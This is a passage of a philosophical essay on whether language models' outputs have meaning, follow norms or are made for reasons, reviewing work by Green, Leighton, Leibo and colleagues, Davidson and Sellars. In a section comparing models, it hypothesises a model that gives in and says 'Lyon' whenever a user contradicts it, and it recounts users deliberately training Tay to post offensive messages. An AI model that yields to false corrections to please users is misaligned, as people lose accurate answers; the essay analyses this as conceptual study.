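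Others make much larger claims for models while also leaving consciousness aside. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) cites Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's manuscript *Going the Whole Hog* as an unusually broad defence of AI cognition. Cappelen and Dever start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands questions. They then argue that, because mental abilities depend on one another, ChatGPT has the others too. Someone who thinks ChatGPT only seems to understand questions will reject the starting observation, so it helps to begin with a more modest claim.

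### Words used as words

Even the very modest claim that a model's sentences consist of words is controversial, since Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that model outputs are meaningless. Green defends the claim in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, using J. L. Austin's distinction between several things people do when they speak.

His example is the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", which means "the dog barks". Someone who doesn't know what it means may still know that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, and that another verb could replace the second. If they say the sentence, they perform a *phatic act*, which is uttering words as words of a language. Someone who also understands the sentence performs a *locutionary act*, as an actor does on stage. To perform an *illocutionary act*, such as warning a postman that the dog barks, the speaker must also be committed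 to what they say.

The Swahili words keep their meaning even when the speaker doesn't know it. If the dog does bark, the speaker has said something true without realising it. But Green says that dust settling on a worktop in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because grammar played no part in how it fell. He argues that models are like the speaker in this respect. Engineers designed them to convey information in ordinary language, and there is strong evidence that they can acquire sophisticated grammar from fairly modest amounts of text. They therefore perform at least phatic acts, and their words, including "every" and "must" as well as names, have their usual meanings.

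On this account, the chatbot's condolence has meaning, just as the identical sentence on the card does. Green thinks critics have confused *linguistic meaning*, which a word has by convention in a community, with *speaker meaning*, which is what someone is trying to get across. For example, his neighbour points to a wolfhound and calls it a beautiful "deerhound". She means the wolfhound, but her word still means a deerhound. So if a model has no intentions, its outputs have no speaker meaning, but its words could still have linguistic meaning.

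Hattiangadi and Schoubye wouldn't accept this as it stands, because they think only a speaker's intention can connect the word "boot" to a car rather than to footwear. But a model that has written "boot" in a paragraph about a British car will probably go on to write "bonnet" and "windscreen", which suggests that something other than an intention can make the connection.

Austin's definition raises a more awkward problem because it requires words "conforming to and as conforming to a certain grammar". Because of the "as", the difference between conforming to a norm and following one matters again. Green takes sensitivity to grammar to be enough to meet this requirement, but a stricter reader could demand that the speaker treat the grammar as a standard.

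Even if he is right, a phatic act falls well short of consoling someone. Green and Jan Michel argued that a police robot could perform a full speech act, but Green leaves open here whether language models can. The chatbot's "I'm so sorry" could be a meaningful English sentence without anyone being sorry. Poibeau similarly argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model can refer successfully and still produce falsehoods, so showing what its words refer to does not settle questions about assertion and accountability.

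#### Whether use is enough

The psychologist Gary Lupyan (2025) is more impressed by what models can do. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, he replies to linguists who faulted ChatGPT for failing to draw a grammatical tree of a contorted sentence. He points out that his five-year-old can't draw one either but is a highly competent speaker. "What counts is use!" he writes. He thinks models show that a general-purpose network can learn a language by predicting text.

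He also describes an informal experiment in which people and GPT-5 wrote sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Participants found GPT-5's sentences about as meaningless as the human ones and could not reliably tell them apart. In preliminary tests, base models struggled to write truly meaningless or ungrammatical sentences. The ability to separate grammar from sense seemed to appear after further training on even a small set of examples, none of which involved judging grammar. Most likely the base models had already learned the difference, and the extra training let them apply it on request. That would support Green, because it suggests that models are sensitive to grammar itself and not only to what people usually write.

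Lupyan compares models' use of language to a Terry Bisson short story in which bears discover fire. People could insist that the bears' fire isn't real fire, or they could admit that they had been wrong about bears. The comparison works well for forming and interpreting sentences, but less well for uses of language that change a speaker's obligations, such as promising. A bear's fire is real if it burns, but a model can produce the words of a promise without settling whether it has taken on an obligation. Lupyan's own examples of use are inferring what people think, communicating goals and persuading people, and a model can do all of these even if it remains unsettled whether it can make a promise.

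### A theory of meaning that doesn't start with minds

Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that inferentialism suits the way models work better than its rivals do, although critics such as Sambrotta rely on it to argue against models.

The usual theory for language models is *distributional semantics*, the view that a word's meaning is the range of contexts it occurs in. Older systems gave each word one fixed list of numbers, and adding the lists for "king" and "woman" gave roughly the same result as adding those for "queen" and "man". Current models give a word different numbers in different contexts, and Arai and Tsugawa cite experiments in which such sums are less accurate. They also complain that the theory explains very little about what meaning is.

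Arai and Tsugawa reject the view that a sentence's meaning consists in the conditions under which it would be true, because they think it would make model outputs meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. This won't persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who accept that conclusion. Arai and Tsugawa have a better argument against theories that base meaning on intentions, which is that nobody can apply those theories to models without first settling whether models have minds. Brandom explains meaning through norms and inferences before he says anything about mental states, so an inferentialist can leave open whether models have minds.

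Inference, substitution and anaphora are the parts of Brandom's theory that matter most to their case. One can *infer* from "The capital of France is Paris" that Paris is in France. The sentence also lets one *substitute* "Paris" for "the capital of France", so if the capital of France is on the Seine, then so is Paris. If someone then asks "Is it a big city?", the word "it" takes its content from "Paris" by *anaphora*. All three are relations between expressions, so a network could learn a great deal about them from text alone.

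Their account of norms is less convincing. Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory of truth for models, based partly on post-training. To make use of people's rankings, engineers train a second network, called a *reward model*, whose scores predict which of two replies people will prefer:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If reply A scores 3 and reply B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 0.88. Training towards high scores also includes a penalty for moving the language model too far from its starting point.

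The formula records which reply won but not why. A reply that says the capital is Lyon and a reply that insults the user may get the same low score for different reasons. Over many comparisons, training can still distinguish the two faults, much as a pupil can work out a teacher's standards from marks without comments. But the model learns the graders' standards. If every grader believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, replies saying so would win, and on a simple consensus theory they would be true. Brandom's own theory avoids this result because it allows that a whole community can be wrong.

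Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge significant tensions between inferentialism and the way networks work, since the theory is about claims and reasons while a network processes numbers that don't correspond neatly to words. They also say that fully establishing their view will take more experiments. But they are too quick to say that the theory should apply to models without serious difficulty because it doesn't require intentions. The theory does require commitments, and knowing how sentences are related isn't the same as being committed to any of them.

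### Responding to norms and owning them

Leighton accepts that models have no commitments of their own, and no beliefs, intentions or awareness, but argues that they take part in language. When a model answers "The capital of France is Paris", people use the answer to plan trips and settle quiz questions. The answer supports the conclusion that Paris is in France and rules out Lyon as the capital. If someone challenges it, the model can adjust. Leighton asks in what sense the model participates, rather than whether it "really" speaks.

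According to Leighton, many theories exclude models by requiring all speech to meet the standard of one kind. Paul Grice, for example, held that a speaker means something by intending to produce a response in an audience, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. But a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without such an elaborate intention. A judge's "I hereby sentence you" gets much of its meaning from the court rather than from the judge's private intentions.

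Leighton thinks proponents of the rival theories can agree that language helps people coordinate, and that coordinating this way takes three abilities. *Uptake* is responding suitably to what someone said, *repair* is clearing up misunderstandings, and *correction* is adjusting after an error. All three appear in an example where a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user explains that they meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and mentions that town's replica Eiffel Tower. Leighton calls this responsiveness to norms, meaning that the model tracks norms and adjusts when it breaks them, which it can do without understanding them as norms.

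To *own* a norm, speakers must also recognise that it binds them and treat their claims as commitments that others can hold them to. Leighton denies that models do this at all. Suppose a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, and the model agrees and apologises. If the user asks again in a new conversation, the model might say Sydney again. Leighton concludes that the correction changed the odds of the next words by becoming part of the text the model was working from, but that the model never really revised anything or recognised that it had made a claim and been wrong.

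This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A man with severe amnesia may learn that his sister has moved to Leeds, apologise for writing to her old address, and write to it again a week later. His second letter shows that the correction didn't last, which is a good reason not to rely on him, but it is little evidence that he failed to recognise his mistake when he apologised.

Leighton argues that giving a system memory, or having it write out its reasoning, wouldn't be enough, because a system can retrieve an earlier statement without owning it. To own it, the system would have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it says later, and take responsibility for any conflict by defending, revising or withdrawing a claim. Leighton says current systems do none of this and treat their old statements as more text to continue from.

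It isn't clear whether these requirements include feeling. Leighton says that ownership needs self-awareness, and that current systems don't feel pressure to reconcile their contradictions. If the pressure has to be an experience, then full speakerhood again requires sentience, which Simonelli's proposal directly challenges. If it is only a reliable tendency to find and resolve one's own contradictions, a system could have it without feeling anything. Leighton calls the gap conceptual and says that better training won't close it, but also limits the analysis to current kinds of model. These statements are compatible if the distinction between owning and not owning what one says is conceptual, and experiments can show whether a particular system meets the requirements for ownership. A future system might then turn out to own what it says.

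Leighton also insists that ownership differs from responsiveness in kind, not just in degree. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne propose a more gradual picture, in which chatbots make *proto-assertions*, somewhat as children do when they start to talk. Sambrotta rejects their view because they credit models with a partial grasp of which claims follow from which.

However, a model can learn what follows from what by learning which words occur together. In one of Leighton's examples, texts that call whales mammals often also call them warm-blooded, because the second claim follows from the first. A model that learns this statistical pattern between words can use it to get from one claim to the other. It has learned the inference, and not only that pair of words, if it also concludes that an animal nobody has written about is warm-blooded when told that the animal is a mammal.

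### Whether responsiveness is only functional appropriateness

Carchidi could agree with almost everything in Leighton's account of what models do. Leighton says that model outputs get their content from the way people take them up, that the commitments belong to people, and that models are tools. So responsiveness without ownership may just be what Carchidi calls functional appropriateness.

Floridi and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same sentence about Paris. They argue that a model doesn't participate, because it produces the sentence without making a commitment it is prepared to defend. They think its apparent competence is inherited from the people who wrote its training text. Leighton also denies that models have commitments, so much of this disagreement is about what to call "participation".

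But the two terms also differ in what they cover. One of Leighton's examples is a map of Pittsburgh, which stays the same when the city builds a new street until somebody redraws it. The map is functionally appropriate because people can interpret it and find their way with it. But it plays no part in its own correction, so it isn't responsive to norms in Leighton's sense. A model can change a route it has suggested when someone mentions the new street, and can also withdraw its advice to leave early. Responsiveness is therefore at least a special kind of functional appropriateness.

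Whether it is anything more depends on what the model is responding to. The examples about Texas and Canberra can't settle this, because the user is right in both. If graders like apologies, a model could learn to give in whenever someone contradicts it, and it would still respond correctly in both examples. Cases where the user is wrong would distinguish this habit from a response to the norm that one should correct one's errors.

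| Situation | A model that gives in when contradicted | A model that responds to the norm |
|---|---|---|
| The user insists that the capital of France is Lyon | It apologises and says Lyon | It keeps to Paris and gives a reason |
| The user says, correctly, that the funeral has moved from Thursday to Friday | It changes the date | It changes the date and withdraws its advice to take Thursday's ferry |
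| Nobody objects, but a document the user uploads shows that an earlier answer was wrong | It leaves the answer alone | It points out the mistake |

Carchidi could reply that a model in the right-hand column is still doing what people want, because its developers wanted it to resist false corrections. He would be right, so passing these tests would show only that the standard isn't the user's wishes. A harder test would give the model evidence against an answer it was trained to give. Suppose graders had rewarded "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and the model read the country's official documents and concluded that its usual answer was wrong. It would then be using a norm about evidence to reject an answer its graders had rewarded.

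Carchidi could still say that the developers wanted accuracy in general, and that the model served this purpose. But a good teacher also wants her pupils to be accurate, even when they have to correct her. If serving a purpose that someone else instilled makes a correction merely functional, the pupils' corrections are merely functional too. Carchidi would need another way to distinguish the pupils from the model, such as his claim that stimuli don't cause what people say.

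Ownership would require different evidence again. Suppose the family's assistant finds out that the cousin has the wrong date for the funeral. An assistant that responds to a norm of accuracy will tell him the right date, whoever misled him. If it owns its claims and gave him the wrong date itself, it should also tell him that the mistake was its own and check whether it misled anyone else. Researchers could change only the record of who gave him the wrong date and see whether the assistant's behaviour changed in these ways. Leighton could object that the assistant was treating the claim as its own without recognising it as its own, but would then have to say what recognition adds and whether a being could have it without sentience.

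## The view that human appropriateness is also learned from social approval

Most of the views so far disagree about models but assume that people have purposes, commitments or ownership of what they say. Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities question the human side of the comparison. They write that their analysis "treats humans like AIs and AIs like humans", and they model a person as having something like a language model in the brain. If they are right, critics can't dismiss a chatbot's condolence as fitting only because people approved of similar replies, since a friend's condolence fits for much the same reason.

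Leibo and colleagues define appropriateness by its role, which is to guide people by prescribing and proscribing conduct, dress and speech. Among strangers, behaviour is appropriate when it is *normative*, meaning that a widespread, conventional pattern of approval encourages it or a similar pattern of disapproval discourages the alternative. They call anything that conveys approval or disapproval a *sanction*, so a smile and a prison sentence both count. A pattern is conventional if people repeat it mainly because others have done so before. For example, English speakers answer the phone with "hello", but "duck duck duck" would work just as well if everyone had always said it.

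### How people decide what to do

Economists often model a decision as listing the options, working out the consequences of each and choosing the one with the highest expected value. Leibo and colleagues prefer to model it using three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? They think people behave as if they had answered these questions, not that people silently recite them.

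In their model, what a person observes brings relevant memories to mind. A network like a language model then predicts what this person would do next, and the person does it. Their example is Alice, who is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. She will probably eat the apple. If she remembers that Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana instead. If the banana is replaced with a plate, she doesn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because the network would hardly ever predict that she eats one.

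The friend who hears about the death would go through the same steps. She would recognise a bereavement, see herself as an old friend, and write something kind because that is what old friends do. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) extend this account to reasoning itself. They treat the economist's procedure as one more practice that people learn to use where it is appropriate. Calculating expected value is appropriate when choosing a mortgage, but a son who did so to decide whether to attend his father's funeral would shock his family.

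Part of the evidence comes from patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. Experimenters can show one hemisphere a reason to do something and show the other hemisphere, which controls speech, a different reason. When asked why they acted, patients confidently give the reason that the speaking hemisphere saw, although the other hemisphere prompted the action. This resembles reasoning traces that have little to do with a model's answer. The experiments show that people can invent reasons without noticing, but not that they usually do. Leibo and colleagues also allow that an invented reason can later become a real cause if other people repeat it and the speaker absorbs it.

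Their case for the whole model is modest. They think theories based on reward or utility can explain the same behaviour, but argue that theirs is simpler because nobody has to specify in advance what a person finds rewarding. They also say they aren't describing how people "really are", since they judge a theory by its usefulness. Even if it is useful to model people as pattern completers, that doesn't establish that people and chatbots work alike.

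### What approval and disapproval do

A sanction in this theory differs from a reward or punishment, because it can work on people who never receive it. Suppose a guest makes a joke at a funeral and an aunt complains about it afterwards to a cousin. The guest may never find out, but the cousin has learned something about funerals. Leibo and colleagues call a person sensitive to a sanction if remembering it makes the act less likely:

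P(joke | funeral, memory of the joke and the complaint) < P(joke | funeral, memory of the joke alone).

They cite a study of the Turkana, herders in north-west Kenya who organise cattle raids without any central authority. People there were more willing to criticise or shun a warrior who had broken a norm by fleeing than one who had broken no norm but fought badly, though both had let the raiders down.

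Disapproval also affects people differently depending on whether a norm is explicit or implicit. An explicit norm influences behaviour when someone recalls it, as when a player follows the rules of a new card game. An implicit norm has already shaped the network that makes the predictions. Explicit norms can become implicit with repetition, so a driver who once had to remember a new law may later obey it without thinking.

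Explicit and implicit norms can conflict. If the posted speed limit is 65 miles an hour but everyone expects 75, the same driver may obey the sign one day and match the other drivers the next. Leibo and colleagues think that people usually follow the implicit norm in private, where nobody will punish the choice. They use this to explain the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that people condemn acts such as eating one's own dead pet dog, and go on condemning them after running out of reasons. These people have a firm sense of what is appropriate but can't justify it. So if a speaker has to be able to give reasons, as followers of Sellars hold, people fail to meet that requirement fairly often too.

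The comparison with chatbots is weaker for post-training. A grader's score comes without an explanation, so it is much more like the reward that Leibo and colleagues removed from their account of people than like the aunt's complaint. A model learns in a more human way when it reads about disapproval, either in its training text or during a conversation.

### What the theory implies for AI systems

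Leibo and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't look for a single standard of appropriate output. A chatbot often lacks information about who is using it, or whether it is being used in a library or a comedy club, so its makers train it to sound like a corporate helpline. They also point out that the company can tell the people who rate the chatbot's replies to apply its rules and ignore their own preferences, which may make the raters more like jurors than voters. In that case, the approval that shaped the chatbot comes from a company rather than from a whole community, as it does for a person.

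Leibo and colleagues would prefer many systems, each adapted by the group that uses it. A system could learn from users' complaints, from moderators' past decisions to ban people, and from watching members of the group correct each other. It would keep learning, because norms change. They say they care about which obligations it would be useful for a community to give such a system, not whether it is conscious.

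This proposal needs some way to decide whose approval counts. In 2016 a group of users deliberately trained Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages. Tay was responding to encouragement, but from people who wanted it to misbehave. Leibo and colleagues suggest checking whether users are trustworthy guides to a norm, and testing what a system has learned before putting it into use. They find it harder to say what should happen if an extremist network instructs its own chatbot to deny the Holocaust, since the members would approve of the output even though it was false. Leibo and colleagues say that whether the maker of the underlying model should intervene depends on the circumstances and the law.

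### Finding out which norms a group enforces

A system that belongs to a community would need *normative competence*, which *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) defines as the ability to identify and follow the norms a group enforces, independently of any norms the system already knows from training. A chatbot that offers sympathy to the bereaved may only be repeating its training data. To rule this out, Wynn and colleagues invented 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because".

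In the experiment, a small model joined two other models that were discussing difficult exam questions. Only those two had access to the norm. If the newcomer's message followed it, they shared their reasoning, which helped the newcomer answer correctly. Otherwise they replied "No response." The newcomer could also observe some rounds without taking part.

Even with memory of the last ten debates, the newcomer's accuracy stayed below 30%, and a version powered by one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models also hardly ever followed the norms. Wynn and colleagues then tried four designs for a *normative module*, a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it.

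| Module | What it works from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Messages from the insiders | Rewrites the newcomer's message to resemble them |
| Infer + Edit | Messages from the insiders | Works out a rule, then applies it |
| Contrastive | The insiders' messages and the newcomer's rejected ones | Looks for what separates them |
| Theory of Mind | Recent debates | Estimates what each participant believes the norm to be, and revises its own guess |

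The modules helped considerably, though success varied with the norm and the model. They also made the newcomer aware that there were norms to look for, which may explain some of the improvement.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual insiders habits that nobody enforced. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, while the habits involved a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The module treated all four as required in every response. In general, the models that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. Modules that took rejections into account copied somewhat less.

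Copying everything is reasonable when it has no downside. A visitor at an unfamiliar funeral might do it, and young children copy pointless actions because they think the actions are required. Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying a disadvantage by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the insiders habits such as starting with a sonnet. Children in a comparable experiment had stopped copying pointless actions that held them back, but the models kept copying. With the best model, Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

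These results bear on Leibo and colleagues' theory, which separates conventions, which people repeat because of precedent, from norms, which depend on sanctions. The models were very sensitive to precedent but much less sensitive to sanctions. Leibo and colleagues predict that newcomers will adopt a group's norms, provided they recognise its sanctions and complete patterns much as its members do. The models in this experiment may not have recognised the sanctions. The experiment tested only a few models on one kind of task, so stronger models may do better.

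Made-up norms about wording are also a narrow sample. *NormGym* (2026), another test of normative competence, has 50 hidden norms, including some about access, procedure and coordination with others. Some concern who may take a seat and in what order. A newcomer has to infer the norms from others' behavior and public sanctions while pursuing its own goal.

### Having a reason as being predictable

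Someone could object that even a newcomer that had learned the right rule would only be avoiding a sanction, and wouldn't have a reason for what it wrote. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that having a reason required unusually little. In *True Believers* (1981), he described a strategy for predicting behaviour that he called the *intentional stance*. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett argued that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably, and in great variety, really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact about whether it acts for reasons.

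He saw that this might include too much. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but we already knew it would stay put, so the supposition adds nothing. Supposing that the condolence card has beliefs and desires adds nothing either. Using the strategy with the friend lets us predict a great deal, for example that she will probably phone in the evening and won't send her holiday photographs that day.

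Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. He argued that they would miss something real. A stockbroker can place the same order by phone or in writing, and only someone who knows what the stockbroker wants can see what these different movements have in common. So a complete account of a model's arithmetic wouldn't show that the model has no reasons.

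By this standard, chatbots have reasons to the extent that we can predict what they do by attributing reasons to them. Someone who assumes that a chatbot wants to comfort the user will predict different replies to a death and a retirement, and will usually be right. But someone who assumes that it wants to produce whatever graders like will make the same predictions. To choose between these assumptions, we need situations in which comforting the user and pleasing graders would take different replies.

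*Reading the Room* describes such a situation. If we assume that the newcomer wants to join the discussion and knows which rule is enforced, we would predict that it leaves out the sonnet. It includes the sonnet, so the simpler prediction that it copies what it sees is more accurate. Dennett's followers could reply that the newcomer had a false belief, since the module's description listed the habits as requirements. A person who thought a sonnet was compulsory would write one too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models were bad at working out norms, but weaker evidence that they had no reasons at all.

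Dennett's account also differs from Leibo and colleagues' on evidence. His strategy begins with what an agent ought to believe, given the evidence available to it, but they think that standards of evidence themselves depend on what a community accepts. That makes it harder for them to explain how a community could be mistaken.

### When a whole community is wrong

Leibo and colleagues accept that approval can support terrible practices. They mention slavery, which slaveholding societies considered appropriate, and deny that "appropriate" means "morally good". Their account also covers reformers. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama in 1955, she broke a norm deliberately, which they say people do to weaken a norm they oppose. Her act was inappropriate by the prevailing norm, but they don't have to conclude that it was wrong.

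Their account has more difficulty explaining a reformer's moral claims. It holds that someone who calls an action moral asserts that the community approves of it and disapproves of the alternative. If so, a lone critic who called slavery immoral in a society that fully approved of it was saying something false. Critics sometimes belong to a smaller community that agrees with them, as Parks did, but the first person to object may not have one.

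Leibo and colleagues could answer that the critic's remark is itself a sanction, meant to change what people approve of, which fits their claim that the function of moral talk is sanctioning. They also explain why changing what people approve of is so difficult. If each of n people independently does their part in a custom with probability r, the chance that everyone does is rⁿ. For a minute's silence with twenty mourners, this is about 0.82 if each is 99% reliable and about 0.36 if each is 95% reliable. One person can easily spoil the silence but can't establish a new custom alone. In one experiment they cite, a minority changed the whole group's convention once it made up about a quarter of the members.

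But this explains only how a reformer succeeds. A bad cause can also win over a quarter of a group, and the critic of slavery would have been right even if nobody had ever listened.

A better answer uses the difference between explicit and implicit norms. A community may declare that the law protects everyone equally, yet punish people for sitting in the wrong part of a bus. A reformer can point out that the punishment conflicts with the declaration. The community disapproves of her conclusion, but the conclusion follows from something the community accepts, just as Leila was committed to a claim about the ferry strike that she had never considered. Leibo and colleagues can therefore allow that most people are wrong by their own standards.

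However, they also hold that a community's norms determine which arguments count as good ones. It is unclear what would make the reformer's inference valid if everyone rejected it. They resist ranking such norms from a "view from nowhere", but say a community can judge them by how well they serve its goals. Forecasters, for example, have adopted habits that improve their accuracy, and whether a forecast comes true doesn't depend on anyone's approval. In another example, a group avoids poisonous plants because it considers them sacred to the gods. Its explanation is wrong, but the rule keeps people alive because the plants are poisonous whether or not anyone approves of eating them.

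So the theory leaves room for one kind of correctness that isn't approval. It is less clear what would correspond to the poison in a moral case. Leibo and colleagues suggest that societies may need certain norms to survive, such as limits on harm, but take no position on whether these are universal truths. Survival would be a poor test anyway, since slave-owning societies lasted for centuries. Leibo and colleagues can still condemn slavery by their own standards, and they insist that people feel the local parts of their morality as strongly as the parts they share with others. But they can't explain why a critic of slavery was already right when those standards had no supporters.

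This limits what their account of learning can show. People may well learn what is appropriate from approval, and Sellars also thought that adults train children into norms before the children understand them. But a person can later ask whether what others approve of is right. The theory can describe how someone comes to ask this, since they may answer "What kind of person am I?" with "someone who objects". A model can produce an abolitionist's speech in the same way, though its training on abolitionists' speeches makes this easier.

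If a model objected to something all its graders approved of, training would tend to suppress the objection, because a low rating doesn't distinguish a justified objection from a mistake. Parents discourage unwelcome objections too, but their children also meet people whom the approved practice harms, and some of the children change their minds.

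## Whether behaviour produced by causes can be right for a reason

Human conduct may be caused as fully as a chatbot's replies are. A parent's frown at a child's joke changes what the child does next, just as a grader's low mark changes how a chatbot replies. When a friend writes "I'm so sorry", her brain, her upbringing and a message on her phone may well have caused every word. Some critics of language models argue that a chatbot's reply is caused by its training text, the graders' marks and the user's message, which seems to leave no role for reasons. That argument would apply to the friend's words too if they were caused in this way.

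If behaviour can't be right for a reason when it has causes, people's condolences may not be right for a reason either, since they also have causes. If it can, the critics can't rule out a model's output just because it has causes. They have to say which kinds of cause prevent behaviour from being right for a reason.

### Whether human speech has causes

*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* quotes Georges Rey's view that human behaviour is "every bit as 'compelled' as the state and motions of any machine". On this view, a remark has too many causes for us to list, just as nobody can say why a leaf blowing down a street stopped at one door and not the next.

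Carchidi answers that nobody has found the stimulus that causes an ordinary remark. He uses "cause" to mean an identifiable starting point with a systematic connection to an outcome. He accuses his opponents of assuming that such causes exist, which is what they need to show.

He is right that Rey's claim goes beyond the evidence, since nobody has traced all the causes of even one ordinary sentence. But the lack of an identifiable stimulus is weak evidence that a remark has no causes, because many of its causes would be inside the speaker. The friend may ask about the boat because she remembers an afternoon when the father showed her the half-built hull. No observer could have picked out that memory in advance, and she might have trouble identifying it herself.

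Carchidi also allows that science may one day explain ordinary speech, though perhaps with a different idea of causation. Suppose it does, and we learn what caused the friend's message. The message would still have answered the bereaved man's news, and she would still have meant it, so he wouldn't have to conclude that it had been only functionally appropriate. If so, a lack of causes was never what made it appropriate. Carchidi could reply that her causes would be of a different sort from a model's, but then he would have to say what is wrong with the model's sort.

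As Carchidi describes their 2025 paper, the neuroscientists Potter and Mitchell propose a different notion of causation, one that extends over time and doesn't reduce everything to the smallest parts. They think an explanation of what an animal does has to include what its internal states mean. On this view, the friend asks about the boat partly because something in her brain represents the father as having been building one.

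Carchidi objects that this account describes speech without explaining it, because it starts with someone who already uses language meaningfully, and that ability is what it was supposed to explain. He also thinks it uses the word "cause" so broadly that it covers whatever produces intentional and appropriate behaviour, and that what Potter and Mitchell call a cause may really be a reason.

The meanings of internal states could help to explain speech if something else explained how those states get their meanings, just as a doctor can explain a fever by an infection and leave biologists to explain where bacteria come from. The objection would be strong if no such independent explanation could be given. If meanings can explain speech in this way, it is an open question whether a model has states with the right kind of meaning.

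### Reasons as causes

Carchidi considers a theory faulty if the causes it proposes turn out to be reasons. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that reasons are causes. Many philosophers at the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, held that giving a reason for an action shows the action's point and is quite unlike naming a cause.

For Davidson, a reason consists of an attitude, such as wanting something, and a belief that the action will help to achieve it. Suppose the friend has two reasons for asking the bereaved man, "Did he ever finish the boat?" She wants to comfort him and believes that he would like to talk about his father. She also wants to buy the boat and believes that it will soon be for sale. Either reason makes sense of her question, but she may have asked it for only one of them. Davidson argued that the best account of the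 difference between the reason she acted on and the one she merely had is that the first caused her to ask.

If he is right, a remark can be caused and still be made for a reason. An uncaused remark would be a puzzle for Carchidi's side, because it is hard to see how anyone could make it *because* a man's father had died.

Davidson also answered the objection that nobody can find laws connecting reasons with actions. Suppose a hurricane causes a disaster. One newspaper reports the hurricane on page 5 on Tuesday, and another reports the disaster on page 13 on Wednesday. No law connects events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13, but laws may connect the same two events described in other terms, such as wind speed and air pressure. So even if Chomsky is right that no law connects stimuli with remarks, the remarks could still have causes.

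However, a reason can cause behaviour that isn't done for that reason. Davidson later described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be free of the weight and the danger. This desire so unnerves him that his grip loosens. The desire gives him a reason to let go and causes his hand to open, but he doesn't let go for that reason. Davidson said that the reason has to cause the action in the right way, and he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

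A model could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose post-training has taught a chatbot to apologise whenever a message reports that something has gone wrong. It will write "I'm so sorry" to a user whose father has died and to one whose laptop has broken. The father's death does cause the apology, but only because it counts as something going wrong, just as the broken laptop does. This is a much better reason for calling the reply a mere imitation of condolence than the fact that it had a cause.

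Davidson himself wouldn't have been quick to credit models with reasons. He thought that having beliefs requires the ability to interpret other speakers and some idea of what it is to be mistaken. In a 1990 essay on Turing's test, he argued that a typed conversation can't show that a machine means anything, because the judge can't see how its words are connected to the things they are about. So his argument that reasons can be causes removes one objection to models without showing that they have what he thought reasons require. Models get most of what they have from training, and philosophers have described at least three ways in which training could produce more than conformity.

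### Trainers who know the norm

A child learning the word "red" doesn't know any rules about it. As O'Shea (2012) explains in *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature*, Sellars thought the relevant rule is about how things ought to be: people ought to respond to red things with "red". The adults know this, so they praise and correct the child until she does. The resulting regularity in her speech has ordinary causes, but unlike the regularity with which chalk falls, it exists only because somebody knew what ought to happen.

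Sellars called this kind of behaviour pattern-governed, and it lies somewhere between conforming to a norm and following one. A two-year-old who says "sorry" to a crying cousin may not know that one ought to console people. She says it because her father believes one ought to and trained her to do it. His own parents had trained him. O'Shea quotes the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who includes this training of the trainers in her account of what gives a community's words their meaning.

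Post-training fits the description well. A grader reads "My father died this morning" and a reply about having to open the shop, and marks the reply down for being cold. The grader is following a norm of condolence, and the mark makes cold replies less likely. When the model later produces "I'm so sorry", it does so partly because people held that norm. The driver whose engine stalls at a red light doesn't stop because of the traffic rules in even this indirect way. So Sellars could grant a model roughly what the two-year-old has, which is more than many critics allow.

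One could object that this is too easy to achieve, since a dog trained to put its paw on the knee of anyone who is crying would also behave that way because a person knew what ought to happen. Sellars can answer that "sorry" and "red" belong to a large system of trained responses, which includes drawing conclusions from what other people say. O'Shea similarly thinks that a trained response is an assertion only within a whole practice of giving reasons. Unlike the dog's single trick, a model's condolence belongs to a very large repertoire, including replies about wills, ferries and grief.

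A child can conform to a rule without knowing it. When she is older and tells her brother that he ought to write to a widowed neighbour, she is acting on that rule. Language models now do something that looks similar when they grade other models' replies, but the grading may be only another trained pattern. In that case, the norm would still come from the people who wrote the grading instructions, no matter how many models came between them and the final reply.

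Sellars doesn't fully explain how a learner gets from fitting a rule to acting on it. He thought that norms depend on the intentions of individuals and communities, and O'Shea describes the task of explaining these intentions scientifically as unfinished. Brandom, whose work critics often use against models, writes in a passage O'Shea quotes that people need only reliable dispositions to respond to words and things to take part in giving and asking for reasons. He adds that nobody could translate a description of people as speakers into a description of those dispositions. If he is right, a child doesn't acquire anything beyond such dispositions when she becomes a speaker, so critics can't exclude models for lacking some further ingredient.

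### What selection makes a failure

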